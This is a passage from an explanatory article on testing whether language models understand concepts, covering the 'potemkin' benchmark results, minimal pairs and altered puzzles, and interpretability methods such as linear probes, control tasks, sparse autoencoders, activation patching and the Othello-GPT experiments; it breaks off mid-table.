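Psychologists would call this a problem of construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines as whether a test measures what it is supposed to. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) makes a similar argument about psychological tests. Designers calibrate these tests on a particular population, such as English-speaking adults, that does not include language models. The test still produces a score for a model, but nobody has established what that score means.

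### Defining a concept and using it

To find out whether potemkins occur, Mancoridis and colleagues chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques (such as haiku and slant rhyme), 9 game theory ideas (such as Pareto optimality) and 11 psychological biases (such as the sunk cost fallacy). They treated a correct definition as the keystone and then tested whether the model could use the concept. They gave four tasks to each of seven models, all from 2024 or early 2025.

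**Define.** The model defined each concept, and the researchers graded the definitions.

In the classification task, the model decided whether an example was an instance of the concept. Each concept in literary techniques and game theory had five true and five false examples. For the biases, the model read 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists had judged each post for two biases, and the majority judgment was the right answer.

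In the Generate task, the model had to produce an example under extra constraints. For instance, it might write an analogy about friendship that used dialogue and contained the word "gravity", or construct a game with a given number of Pareto-optimal outcomes and no repeated payoffs.

In the editing tasks, the model changed an example so that it became, or stopped being, an instance of the concept. One task might have been to complete a haiku with a missing section.

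In the opening example of a paper by Mancoridis and colleagues, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. The researchers then gave it a four-line poem whose first line ended in "out" and asked it to fill in the missing last word of the third line. It supplied "soft", which doesn't rhyme with "out", and it seemed to recognise this when they asked about the two words.

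The models defined concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The table shows how often they then misapplied the concepts they had defined correctly.

| Model | Wrong when classifying | Wrong when generating | Wrong when editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 29% | 43% | 36% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 38% | 36% |
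| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL (72B) | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| Overall | 28% | 40% | 40% |

The classification figures here are half the published ones, because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rates so that a model guessing "yes" or "no" at random would have a potemkin rate of 1. They reported an overall rate of 0.55. (The version in the conference proceedings has 0.44, which must be a mistake, since no single model's rate is below 0.47.) A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that the doubling makes the numbers look worse and harder to interpret. Doubling makes sense if a model either knows an answer or guesses, because twice its error rate is then the share of questions on which it guesses. But readers can easily mistake 0.55 for the share of wrong answers, which is only about 28%. The post also mistakenly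 halves the rates for generating and editing, which the paper had never doubled.

The post's objection to the keystone is more serious. Students can memorise a definition without being able to apply it, and the paper includes no group of people who did the same tasks. If many people who can define a slant rhyme also misclassify some, then a correct definition is not a keystone, and the models' errors are ordinary errors rather than potemkins. Mancoridis and colleagues answer with examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make. Rhyming "out" with "soft" is a convincing example, but selected examples cannot show how much of the 28% or the 40% consists of such mistakes. The post's author would also have liked a human baseline, but doubts that people would do as badly as the models.

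Some tasks test more than the concept. Generated examples had to meet extra constraints, so a game could fail for repeating a payoff. Scores for generating examples were especially low in game theory, where Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every time. But each model produced only one example per concept there, so these scores rest on nine games at most. For the psychological biases, a wrong answer means disagreeing with at least two of three psychologists about a Reddit post. DeepSeek-R1 misclassified about 41% of those cases but only 9% in game theory, where the definitions are exact.

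Mancoridis and colleagues also tried larger keystone sets, which required a model to classify several examples correctly as well as define the concept. They then counted the model as understanding the concept if it answered ten more questions correctly. The larger sets helped only modestly, but ten correct answers in a row is a demanding standard. A model that was right 90% of the time, independently on each question, would meet it only 35% of the time.

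### Models that disagree with themselves

A model that misuses a concept might have a consistent but wrong interpretation of it, or it might have no single interpretation. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write five true and five false examples of each concept. In a separate query, each model then judged whether its own example was an instance of the concept. The incoherence score is twice the share of judgments that disagree with what the model intended when it wrote the example, so 0 means perfect consistency and 1 is the score expected from random answers.

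GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61, which means they contradicted themselves in almost a third of cases. The average over all nine models was 0.22, or 11% of cases. The framework assumes that each model has one interpretation f, which looks doubtful for GPT-4o because its answer depends on whether it is writing or judging examples. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 0.04 but still misclassified about 24% of other people's examples, which fits a stable misunderstanding, or a disagreement with the labels, better than incoherence. It may also have written easier examples for itself than the researchers chose.

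Another procedure used questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark. Whenever a model answered a question correctly, it had to write five related questions, answer them, and grade the answers in a separate query. It also had to write slightly wrong answers and grade those, because a model that marked every answer correct would otherwise look consistent. In one case, Claude wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers and correctly answered that they were third cousins, but then marked that answer wrong.

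The grades differed from the expected ones in 31% of cases, which the paper doubles to 0.62 and reports as a lower bound. The reasoning is that a disagreement shows a mistake in either the answer or the grade, while an agreement may hide a mistake in both. This reasoning holds for answers that were meant to be correct. But when the model has to introduce an error, its answer may still be correct. If it then marks that answer correct, the procedure counts a misunderstanding where there may be none.

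### Newer models

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a rerun of the original benchmark on models released in 2026. The closest follow-up is *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026), which has the same first author as the potemkin paper. It tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on 491 concepts. Each model produced something with a specified property and then judged whether it had that property. Agreement was adjusted for chance, so 0 means chance level and 1 means perfect agreement.

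Average agreement was 0.89 when a model judged its own valid examples of a concept and 0.67 when it judged its own invalid ones. For yes-or-no judgements, these figures correspond to incoherence scores of 0.11 and 0.33, so models still contradicted themselves. These scores are hard to compare with the 2025 average of 0.22 because the concepts were different. One test asked models to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, and then to answer it. GPT-5.2 scored 0.13 with a standard error of 0.16, so the sample doesn't show that it did better than chance. The score does not show whether the rewriting or the answering went wrong.

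Consistency is also a poor measure of correctness. When Mancoridis and Hitzig compared the models on medical cases, the more consistent models reproduced more of the mistakes that physicians had confirmed. This is possible because someone who always uses quus will give the same wrong answer, 5, each time they are asked the same question.

Other studies compare what a model can explain with what it does. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) describes how Claude Sonnet 4 correctly explained how to compare decimals, using 9.90 and 9.11 as an example, but could not reliably make such comparisons. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) tested two small OpenAI models on choosing strategies in a simulated market. GPT-4.1-mini described a correct strategy in roughly 30% of cases but acted correctly in only 1 of 135.

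GPT-5-mini did better, and in one condition it described the correct strategy as often as it chose it, in 25.9% of cases. *Scaffolding the Strategist* treats this as closing the gap between knowing and doing, yet its table lists a gap of 14.8%. The figures would fit 27 cases in which the model described the correct strategy seven times and chose it seven times, but did both only three times. It would then have described the right strategy without following it in four cases (14.8%), and followed it without describing it in four others. Neither model described the strategies well, so these results are weak evidence about a model that has passed a keystone test.

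### Questions that separate rival rules

Random questions can miss a wrong rule, so a tester can instead choose a specific rival rule and look for inputs on which it gives a different answer from the concept. One way is to use minimal pairs, which are inputs that differ in a single respect that should change the answer. "The key to the cabinet is missing" fits both the rule that the verb agrees with the subject and the rule that it agrees with the nearest noun. Changing "key" to "keys" changes the correct verb to "are", but the nearest-noun rule still gives "is".

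Testers can require a system to get both members of a pair right to earn credit. A system that guesses at random between two answers will then pass a quarter of the pairs. One that gives the same answer to both members will pass none, although it gets half of the individual sentences right. Testers can also show the two sentences together. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) asked GPT-5.4 which of two sentences was grammatical, and randomised their order so that a preference for option A would not help.

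Even when test sentences come in pairs, a system can sometimes get both right from word associations. Winograd schemas are pairs of sentences in which changing one word changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" is the trophy, but if "big" is changed to "small", "it" is the suitcase. A system that always chooses the first noun gets only one of these right. Another pair consists of "The lions ate the zebras because they are predators" and the same sentence with "meaty" as the last word. "Predators" is associated with lions in all kinds of text, and "meaty" fits zebras better, so a system might get both versions right without working out who ate whom.

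Altering a familiar problem can help show whether a system is solving it or repeating a stored answer. In a well-known puzzle, a farmer has to take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds only the farmer and one of them, without leaving the wolf alone with the goat or the goat alone with the cabbage. This takes seven crossings. If the boat can hold all three with the farmer, one crossing is enough, and a system that still answers "seven" has probably repeated the familiar solution. For the same reason, psychologists and computer scientists have altered standard theory-of-mind tests, which ask what another person believes.

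An alteration can also make a problem unsolvable. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) pairs solvable problems about beams, turbine disks and other structures with versions that have no solution. In both main comparisons, the newer model rejected more of the impossible versions than the older one in all five designs. Some weaker models noticed that something was wrong but continued anyway, for example by calculating a bending moment for a beam under a load that would already have made it collapse. Testing only the solvable problems would not have revealed this.

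Where a concept usually comes with a particular cue, the tester can separate them in both directions. Suppose that 90 of 100 test poems are either haikus about nature or other poems about something else, and only 10 break the pattern. A system that calls every nature poem a haiku will score 90%. The same system will score 50% on a set with equal numbers of these four types:

| Poem | Correct answer | Answer from the nature cue |
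| --- | --- | --- |
| 5-7-5, about nature | Haiku | Haiku |
| 5-7-5, about a tax return | Haiku | Not a haiku |
| 5-8-5, about nature | Not a haiku | Haiku |
| 5-8-5, about a tax return | Not a haiku | Not a haiku |

All the errors fall in the two middle rows, which matters more than the 50% figure because it identifies the rule the system is using. The squares that Baker and colleagues built from small curved pieces worked the same way, by separating the overall shape from the look of its edges.

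A system that gets all four types right is not relying on the nature cue alone, but it might still be counting words instead of syllables if the haikus happened to have fewer words. A tester who suspects this can add versions of each type with long words and versions with short words. Each correct answer on these rules out any rule that would have given a different answer, but a tester can't design a question to exclude a rule they haven't thought of.

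## What can be read from a network's activations

Two networks can give the same answers but process their inputs differently. Researchers look for such differences by examining activations, most often with a probe. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, who in 2016 were among the first to train linear probes on the middle layers of networks, compared probes to thermometers that measure the temperature in many places at once. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) instead compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

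### Training a linear probe

Building a probe takes five steps:

1. Choose a concept, such as "the subject is plural".
2. Collect inputs and label each one for the concept.
3. Run the network on each input and record the activations at one layer.
4. Fit a classifier that predicts the labels from the activations, without changing the network's weights.
5. Test the classifier on inputs that it did not see in training.

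A linear probe computes a score s from the activations h₁, h₂, ..., h_d of the layer's d units:

s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + ... + w_d h_d + b

It then turns the score into a probability that the concept applies:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

A positive score gives a probability above one half, so the probe outputs "yes". Fitting the probe means adjusting the weights w and the constant b until it classifies most training examples correctly. With more than two labels, the probe computes a score for each and outputs the label with the highest score.

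Suppose that a layer has only two units and that a researcher records their activations after the last word of each phrase. The probe trains on the first four phrases below and ends up with weights of 2 and 1 and a constant of −5. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Phrase | Used for | Subject | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Score | Probe's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The keys | Training | Plural | 3 | 1 | 2 | Plural |
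| The cabinets | Training | Plural | 2 | 3 | 2 | Plural |
| The key | Training | Singular | 1 | 1 | −2 | Singular |
| The cabinet | Training | Singular | 0 | 3 | −2 | Singular |
| The dogs | Testing | Plural | 3 | 2 | 3 | Plural |
| The dog | Testing | Singular | 1 | 2 | −1 | Singular |
| The key to the cabinets | Testing | Singular | 2 | 2 | 1 | Plural |

A score of 2 corresponds to an 88% probability that the subject is plural, and a score of −2 to 12%. The probe gets every short phrase right but classifies "The key to the cabinets" as plural. The subject was always the last noun in the training phrases, so the probe may have found a direction for whether the last noun is plural. A test with only short phrases would have missed this error, and the probe would have scored 100%.

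### Why a probe can score well

A probe can also score well because it has learned the task by itself. If the activations preserve everything about a picture, a large enough classifier with enough training data can learn to recognise squares from them, just as it could from the pixels. Its accuracy would then be no evidence that the network had learned anything about squares.

A probe could predict parts of speech from a language model's activations without any information about grammar. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that recognises the word "walk" from its activations and has memorised that "walk" is a verb. Hewitt and Liang looked for this problem in part-of-speech probes for ELMo, a 2018 language model.

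To measure how much a probe can memorise, Hewitt and Liang devised control tasks. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which it kept wherever it appeared. "Walk" might always count as an adverb, for example. ELMo could not have learned these random labels from ordinary text, so the probe had to memorise them. They then defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

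| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to ten directions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All four probes did about equally well on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units could memorise almost any labels. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units made it much more selective and barely reduced its accuracy. Training on fewer sentences also improved selectivity. Dropout, a popular method that randomly switches off units during training, did not reliably make probes more selective.

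A probe can also be too simple. On the harder task of finding which word each word depends on grammatically, a simple probe was 91.0% accurate and one with two hidden layers was 92.8% accurate, even after Hewitt and Liang had chosen settings that favoured selectivity. They concluded that the simple probe could not extract some of the information about sentence structure. But the larger probe was less selective (3.0, compared with 7.9 for the simple one), so part of its higher accuracy may come from memorising.

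An untrained network provides another baseline. If a probe does equally well on a network with random weights, the information it uses was probably easy to get from the input. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe reached 96.3% accuracy on an untrained network that received ELMo's basic word vectors, compared with 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second. Although accuracy on the second layer was only 0.3 points higher than on the untrained network, selectivity rose from 20.6 for the untrained network to 26.0 for the first layer and 31.4 for the second. Hewitt and Liang infer that probes on the second layer rely less on recognising individual words and more on what ELMo has computed from the context.

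These figures also show a weakness of control tasks. The same linear probe scored about 76% on the control task with the untrained network, 71% with ELMo's first layer and 65% with its second. Control accuracy therefore depends partly on how easily the activations identify each word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) likewise questions the assumption that control accuracy comes from the probe alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are unlike real language because they give each word only one label, whereas a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes instead to measure how briefly the labels can be encoded using the activations. A probe that has to memorise a label for every word then needs a longer code.

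None of these baselines rules out the possibility that a probe is detecting a property that correlates with the concept in the data. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 datasets for testing probes, one of which contained texts by people and by ChatGPT. They trained a linear probe on this dataset and then ran it on 2.8 million tokens (words and pieces of words) of other text, where it responded most strongly to punctuation. The AI texts in the dataset more often ended in a full stop, while the human texts more often ended in a space. A fair test would need each ending to be equally common in the two kinds of text.

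A control task can also test whether a probe relies on one suspected correlate. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when researchers copy it into another run. Early states work more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position. As one control, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate.

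All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. The measure was AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. AUC was higher on the real labels by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other. Position alone therefore cannot explain the probes' success, although some other correlate still might.

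### Concept vectors and labelled units

Sometimes a researcher wants to know whether a concept matters for a particular answer, such as whether stripes matter when an image model recognises a zebra. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, start with pictures of striped things, which can be as few as 30, and a set of random pictures. They train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart from the activations at one layer. The classifier's weights, scaled to length 1, form the concept activation vector v. For each zebra picture, they then calculate how the model's score for "zebra" would change if the activations moved a tiny step along v:

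S = g₁v₁ + g₂v₂ + ... + g_d v_d

Here g₁ is the rate at which the zebra score rises with the first unit's activation, and so on for the other units. With two units, v = (0.6, 0.8) and rates of 2 and −1, S is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so more "stripedness" would raise the zebra score. The method returns the share of zebra pictures for which S is positive. This share ignores the size of the effect, so it could be 1 even if stripes barely affect any picture's zebra score.

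Any set of pictures, even a random one, yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5. This test shows that the vector has a consistent effect on the zebra score, but not that it represents "striped". When Kim and colleagues made a vector from pictures of CEOs and used it to sort pictures of stripes, pinstripes ranked highest. The vector may have captured suits and ties more than being a CEO. Räz adds that the method can find only linear information.

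Network dissection looks for concepts in single units. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) used pictures in which people had marked the areas that show each of 1,197 visual concepts, such as airplanes, wheels or the colour red. They counted a unit as active wherever its activation was among its top 0.5%, and they accepted an overlap of as little as 4% between the active and marked areas as a match. If a unit is active over 30,000 pixels, airplanes cover 50,000 and 16,000 belong to both, the overlap is 16,000 out of a combined 64,000, or 25%.

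The method labels each matching unit, but it cannot find a concept missing from its list. It also keeps only the best label, so a unit that responds to both cats and cars would appear under just one. Even a good match can mislead, since Räz suggests that the network may detect a shiny tube with horizontal bars where people see a plane.

A layer can contain a lot of information even when few of its units are labelled. Bau and colleagues rotated the activations of a 256-unit layer, replacing each unit with a weighted combination of all the units, and the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. The rotation lost no information, because a network that reversed it could give exactly the same answers as before. In the earlier table of squares and triangles, a linear probe would have found the squares, which network dissection would have missed.

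### Sparse autoencoders

Someone has to choose the concepts before training a probe, making a concept vector or dissecting a network. A sparse autoencoder needs only a large collection of activations, without labels. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each list of activations h from a few entries in a long dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, ..., d_m:

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + ... + z_m d_m

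Training reduces the difference between the two sides while keeping most of the amounts z at zero for any one input. The dictionary can be much longer than the list of activations. One dictionary in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) had 73,728 directions for a layer of 2,304 units. Researchers usually call these directions features, and often have a language model label each one from texts that activate it. These labels can be wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that picked out places in Italy almost perfectly but had the label "names of researchers and scientific authors".

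For a concept that someone has already chosen, a probe trained directly on a network's activations usually works better than one trained on the features of a sparse autoencoder. Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two kinds of probe on Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model. Giving a researcher the feature-based probes as an extra option slightly lowered average performance when data were plentiful, and did not help on average when data were scarce or one label was rare. The feature-based probes often did worse when the test inputs differed from the training inputs. One feature detected "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but only 0.64 on French translations of those sentences.

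Some earlier results had favoured sparse autoencoders, and Kantamneni and colleagues suspect this was partly because the comparisons were weak. On 60 of their datasets, probes on autoencoder features that could use every token of a text outperformed plain probes that could use only the last token 19.6% of the time. This fell to 8.7% when the plain probes could also use every token.

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders find the right directions. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some of which occurred much more often than others. Four kinds of autoencoder each reproduced about 71% of the variation in these activations, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions and the fourth recovered 43%. They mostly missed the rarer directions.

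Nobody knows the right directions in real language models, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which some parts kept their random starting values or stayed close to them. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for how well people or models could interpret the features, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary ones, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 for changing particular facts in the model's output. These results show that good scores on such tests are weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's own features. They don't show that ordinary training achieves nothing, because the rest of each restricted autoencoder still learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found a similar problem when they applied autoencoders to untrained language models. In many settings,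 the features were about as easy to label as those from trained models.

Some of the tests are unreliable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that an autoencoder's scores on two standard measures could get worse as it trained. The most reliable measure used the 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues, but even that one did not reliably distinguish versions of the same design. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, recommend plain probes as the comparison when the concept is known in advance. They still consider sparse autoencoders useful when a researcher does not yet know which concepts to look for.

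### When activations contain a world model

A probe for plural subjects reads one fact about a sentence. A network might also keep track of a whole situation, such as the position of every piece in a game. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose a definition for such cases. One of their examples is a robot vacuum cleaner whose network receives camera pictures of a living room. The network contains a world model if a simple function can turn its activations into the robot's position on a floor plan. The definition uses these parts:

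- w is a state of the world (the room with the robot in it), and α turns it into an input (the camera picture).
- f is the part of the network that turns the input into a layer's activations.
- φ is a function that gives the model of each state (the robot's position on the floor plan).
- g is the probe, which reads the model from the activations.

The layer contains the world model if, for every state w,

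g(f(α(w))) = φ(w)

In the example, the position the probe reads from the activations must match the robot's real position in the room. For actual networks, a good approximation is enough. Both g and φ must be simple. For instance, g might have to be linear and φ something a person can describe. Without such limits, almost any network would qualify, because one could pick any function of the activations and call its result a model.

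A network can meet the definition for uninteresting reasons, even with simple functions. Li and colleagues therefore add conditions that a world model must meet to count as nontrivial.

A world model counts as learned if no equally simple function can read it from the input. In the pictures of squares and triangles, the filled area fails this condition because adding up the pixels gives the area. Li and colleagues warn that simple functions can also read a surprising amount from language data. Simple statistics about which words occur together contain a rough linear model of some social and geographical facts. A linear probe that reads map locations from a language model's activations is therefore not enough to show that the model learned the map.

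A world model is emergent if no simple function can read it from the output. A probe can, unsurprisingly, detect squares in the activations of a network trained to name them, since the network has to produce that answer anyway.

A world model is causal if some aspect of the output depends on it. Li and colleagues mention a network from 2017 that learned to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and had a single unit that tracked whether a review was positive. Fixing the unit at different values made the network write positive or negative text.

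The definition concerns how a network works, not how often it is right. Li and colleagues would not say that a program has a model of tic-tac-toe if it only looks up its answers in a table, as Block's conversation machine does. A network can also have a world model and still make mistakes. Some networks use their model only for certain inputs or, like the Othello network mentioned earlier, combine it with rules of thumb.

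### Failed probes and misread inputs

When a probe fails to find a concept, the network may have encoded it in a form that the probe cannot read. Suppose a unit has an activation of 1 for small shapes, 2 for medium ones and 3 for large ones. No linear probe on this unit can pick out the medium shapes. If its score rises from negative at 1 to positive at 2, it will be even higher at 3, so the probe will label the large shapes as medium too. A probe with two cut-offs could separate the medium shapes from the rest.

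The information may also be in a different layer, or at a different word, from the one the researcher recorded. Räz cites evidence that image networks spread some representations over several consecutive layers. Lamsiyah and colleagues add that a search with a sparse autoencoder can fail because of the autoencoder's dictionary or training data. A feature can also stay inactive because a more specific one responds instead. For instance, a fruit feature might not respond to "banana" if there is a separate banana feature.

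The claim that a layer does not encode a concept means that no possible probe could read the concept there. Failed probes cannot establish this, however many are tried. But a single pair of inputs, a square and a triangle that produce exactly the same activations throughout the layer, would show that no probe can read *square* there without error, for the same reason that no network can learn *square* from the filled area alone. Exact matches are probably rare in large networks, and a near match would be weaker evidence because a sensitive probe might still separate the two.

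An input that a probe misclassifies is even less conclusive, because its label may be wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues studied a standard collection of sentences labeled grammatical or ungrammatical. They looked at sentences labeled grammatical that a linear probe classified as ungrammatical, and found that most were ungrammatical. When three language models labeled 1,000 sentences from the collection, their majority label differed from the original in 25% of cases. Some of the models' labels may also be wrong, since an earlier check with native English speakers found only 13% disagreement.

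The probe can also introduce errors of its own. In the phrase "Environmental Systems Co.", Hewitt and Liang's probes with a hidden layer often labelled "Systems" as a plural proper noun because of its final "s", although it should have been singular. Linear probes made this kind of mistake much less often from the same ELMo activations, so the activations contained enough information for the right answer and the error came from the probes with a hidden layer.

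The invented probe that misread "The key to the cabinets" is just as easy to correct. Changing its constant from −5 to −6.5 lowers every score by 1.5, and the new probe reads all seven phrases correctly. The misread phrase refutes the claim that the original probe detects plural subjects without error, but not the claim that some linear probe could. The researcher would have chosen the new constant to fit this phrase, so they would need to test the corrected probe on new phrases, such as "The dog near the cabinets".

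The network's next word is further evidence. If it continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are", the original probe may have been right that the network represented the subject as plural. If it continues with "is", either the probe was wrong about the activations or the network produced the verb by some other means. To find out which, a researcher has to change the activations along the probe's direction and see whether the verb changes.

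## Whether the network uses what it encodes

The activations that a probe reads may carry accurate information without affecting the network's output. A speedometer needle is similar, since it shows the car's speed but pushing it to zero does not slow the car. Researchers have several ways of altering the activations to test whether they affect the output.

### Removing, adding and copying

Ablation removes part of the activations. Researchers can set a unit to zero, replace its activation with its average over many inputs, or remove the variation in activations along a direction, as Lovering and Pavlick did with the layouts of shapes. If the network uses what they removed, it should get worse at tasks that depend on the concept and at little else.

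Steering pushes the activations towards a concept, either by adding a direction to them or by holding a feature at a chosen value. The output should shift as if the concept were stronger in the input.

In activation patching, a researcher runs the network on inputs A and B, then runs it on A again with some of B's activations in place of A's own. This is also called an interchange intervention, especially when the researcher has predicted what the output should be if the copied activations encode the concept. For instance, A might be "The key to the cabinets" and B "The keys to the cabinet". If the researcher copies only the activations that supposedly encode the subject's number, the model should continue A with "are" instead of "is".

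Steering along a direction may change a network's output even if the network does not normally rely on that direction. Ablation can reveal this, because removing a direction the network does not rely on should leave its ordinary output unchanged. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes steering and ablation as complementary tests.

Any of these changes can have side effects. A unit may never be zero in normal use, so setting it to zero could disrupt the network for reasons unrelated to the concept. For this reason, *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of chess reasoning in a language model, considers a single type of intervention weak evidence and applies six types to the same internal states. Copied activations at least come from a real run, but inserting part of B's state into A's may create a state that no input would produce.

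### An interchange by hand

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and a researcher suspects that it first computes the subtotal a + b and then adds c. Input A is (1, 2, 3), with sum 6, and input B is (4, 5, 6), with sum 15. If unit 1 holds the subtotal, copying its activation from B's run into A's should make the network add B's subtotal, 9, to A's last number, 3. The network should then output 12, which is not the correct sum for either input.

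Here are three invented networks that always add correctly:

| Network | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Answer | Answer to A with unit 1 from B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | a + b | c | Unit 1 + unit 2 | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| Q | a | b + c | Unit 1 + unit 2 | 4 + 5 = 9 |
| R | a + b | a + b + c | Unit 2 | 6 |

A probe would read the subtotal from unit 1 of both P and R without error, but only P gives 12. R's answer comes entirely from unit 2, so unit 1 has no effect on it.

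One swap can succeed by luck. If a, b and c are whole numbers from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 inputs and so a million ordered pairs to try. P gives the predicted answer for every pair. Q gives it only for the 10% where b is the same in both inputs, and R only for the 6.7% where the subtotals are equal.

The theory behind this test is causal abstraction. An algorithm such as "add a and b, then add c" is an abstraction of a network if every change to the algorithm's variables has a matching change in the network, with the same effect on the answer. For unit 1, this means that

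answer to A with unit 1 from B = (a + b in B) + (c in A)

for every pair of inputs A and B. Read strictly, this is a universal claim about pairs, so a single mismatch refutes it. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) also describes causal scrubbing, which checks that the behaviour stays the same as long as the supposed variable does. Copying unit 1 from the input (3, 0, 8) into A's run should leave P's answer at 6, because the subtotal is still 3.

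*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) reports a similar experiment on transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The networks had learned to predict sequences involving two interacting agents, and linear probes could read each agent's beliefs from the networks' activations. When the researchers replaced these beliefs with those from another sequence, the networks predicted the other sequence's next token almost as well as they normally predicted the next token of the sequence they were given. The researchers also mixed the two sets of beliefs in different proportions, and concluded that the networks had learned how the next token depends on the beliefs instead of memorising particular cases.

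### Othello-GPT

The best-known experiments of this kind concern Othello, a game played on an eight-by-eight board. Four discs start in the middle, and black moves first. Each new disc must enclose at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's own colour. The enclosed discs then change colour.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million randomly generated legal games of Othello. Its only input was the list of moves so far, with one token for each of the 60 squares where players can place discs. The input did not specify that the tokens stood for squares on a board, or which squares were next to each other. In new games, the model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.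 To check that it had not just memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without games that open with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. That copy's top prediction was illegal 0.02% of the time.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time at every layer, not much better than on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong 1.7% of the time at the best layer, while their error rate stayed above 25% on an untrained network. They concluded that the model had a nonlinear record of the board.

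Li and colleagues tested whether the model used this record by changing it. They chose one square at a time and adjusted the activations until the probe reported a different state for it. Such a change can affect which moves are legal. Suppose that a row contains one of the player's own discs, then an opponent's disc, then an empty square. The player may move to the empty square because the new disc would enclose the opponent's. If the middle disc belonged to the player, that row would no longer make the move legal. The list of moves given to the model stayed the same, so a model that ignored the record should have made the same predictions as before.

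The adjustment had to cover several layers. In one example, the layer after the first change restored the disc's original colour, and the new colour persisted only after further changes. Adjusting five layers gave the best results.

Li and colleagues made 1,000 interventions that produced boards reachable in a legal game and 1,000 that produced unreachable boards. For each altered board with N legal moves, they compared the model's N most probable moves with the legal ones, and counted both the illegal moves it included and the legal moves it missed. The interventions reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 for the reachable boards and from 2.59 to 0.06 for the unreachable ones. The unreachable boards are the more convincing test, because the model could not have learned which moves go with them from its training games.

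Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network's record of the board was linear. Their linear probes classified each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move, and reached 99.6% accuracy at the best layer, compared with about 75% for earlier linear probes for black and white. Suppose a unit is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". A black disc gives 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is, so no single cut-off on that unit can pick out black discs. The earlier failure of linear probes was therefore evidence only against a linear code for black and white, and left open whether the board was encoded linearly in other terms.

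With the right directions, Nanda and colleagues could change a disc just by adding a vector at each layer. They added the "mine" direction for a square to turn an opponent's disc into the player's own, or the "empty" direction to erase it.

| Change | No intervention | Nonlinear method | Adding a direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
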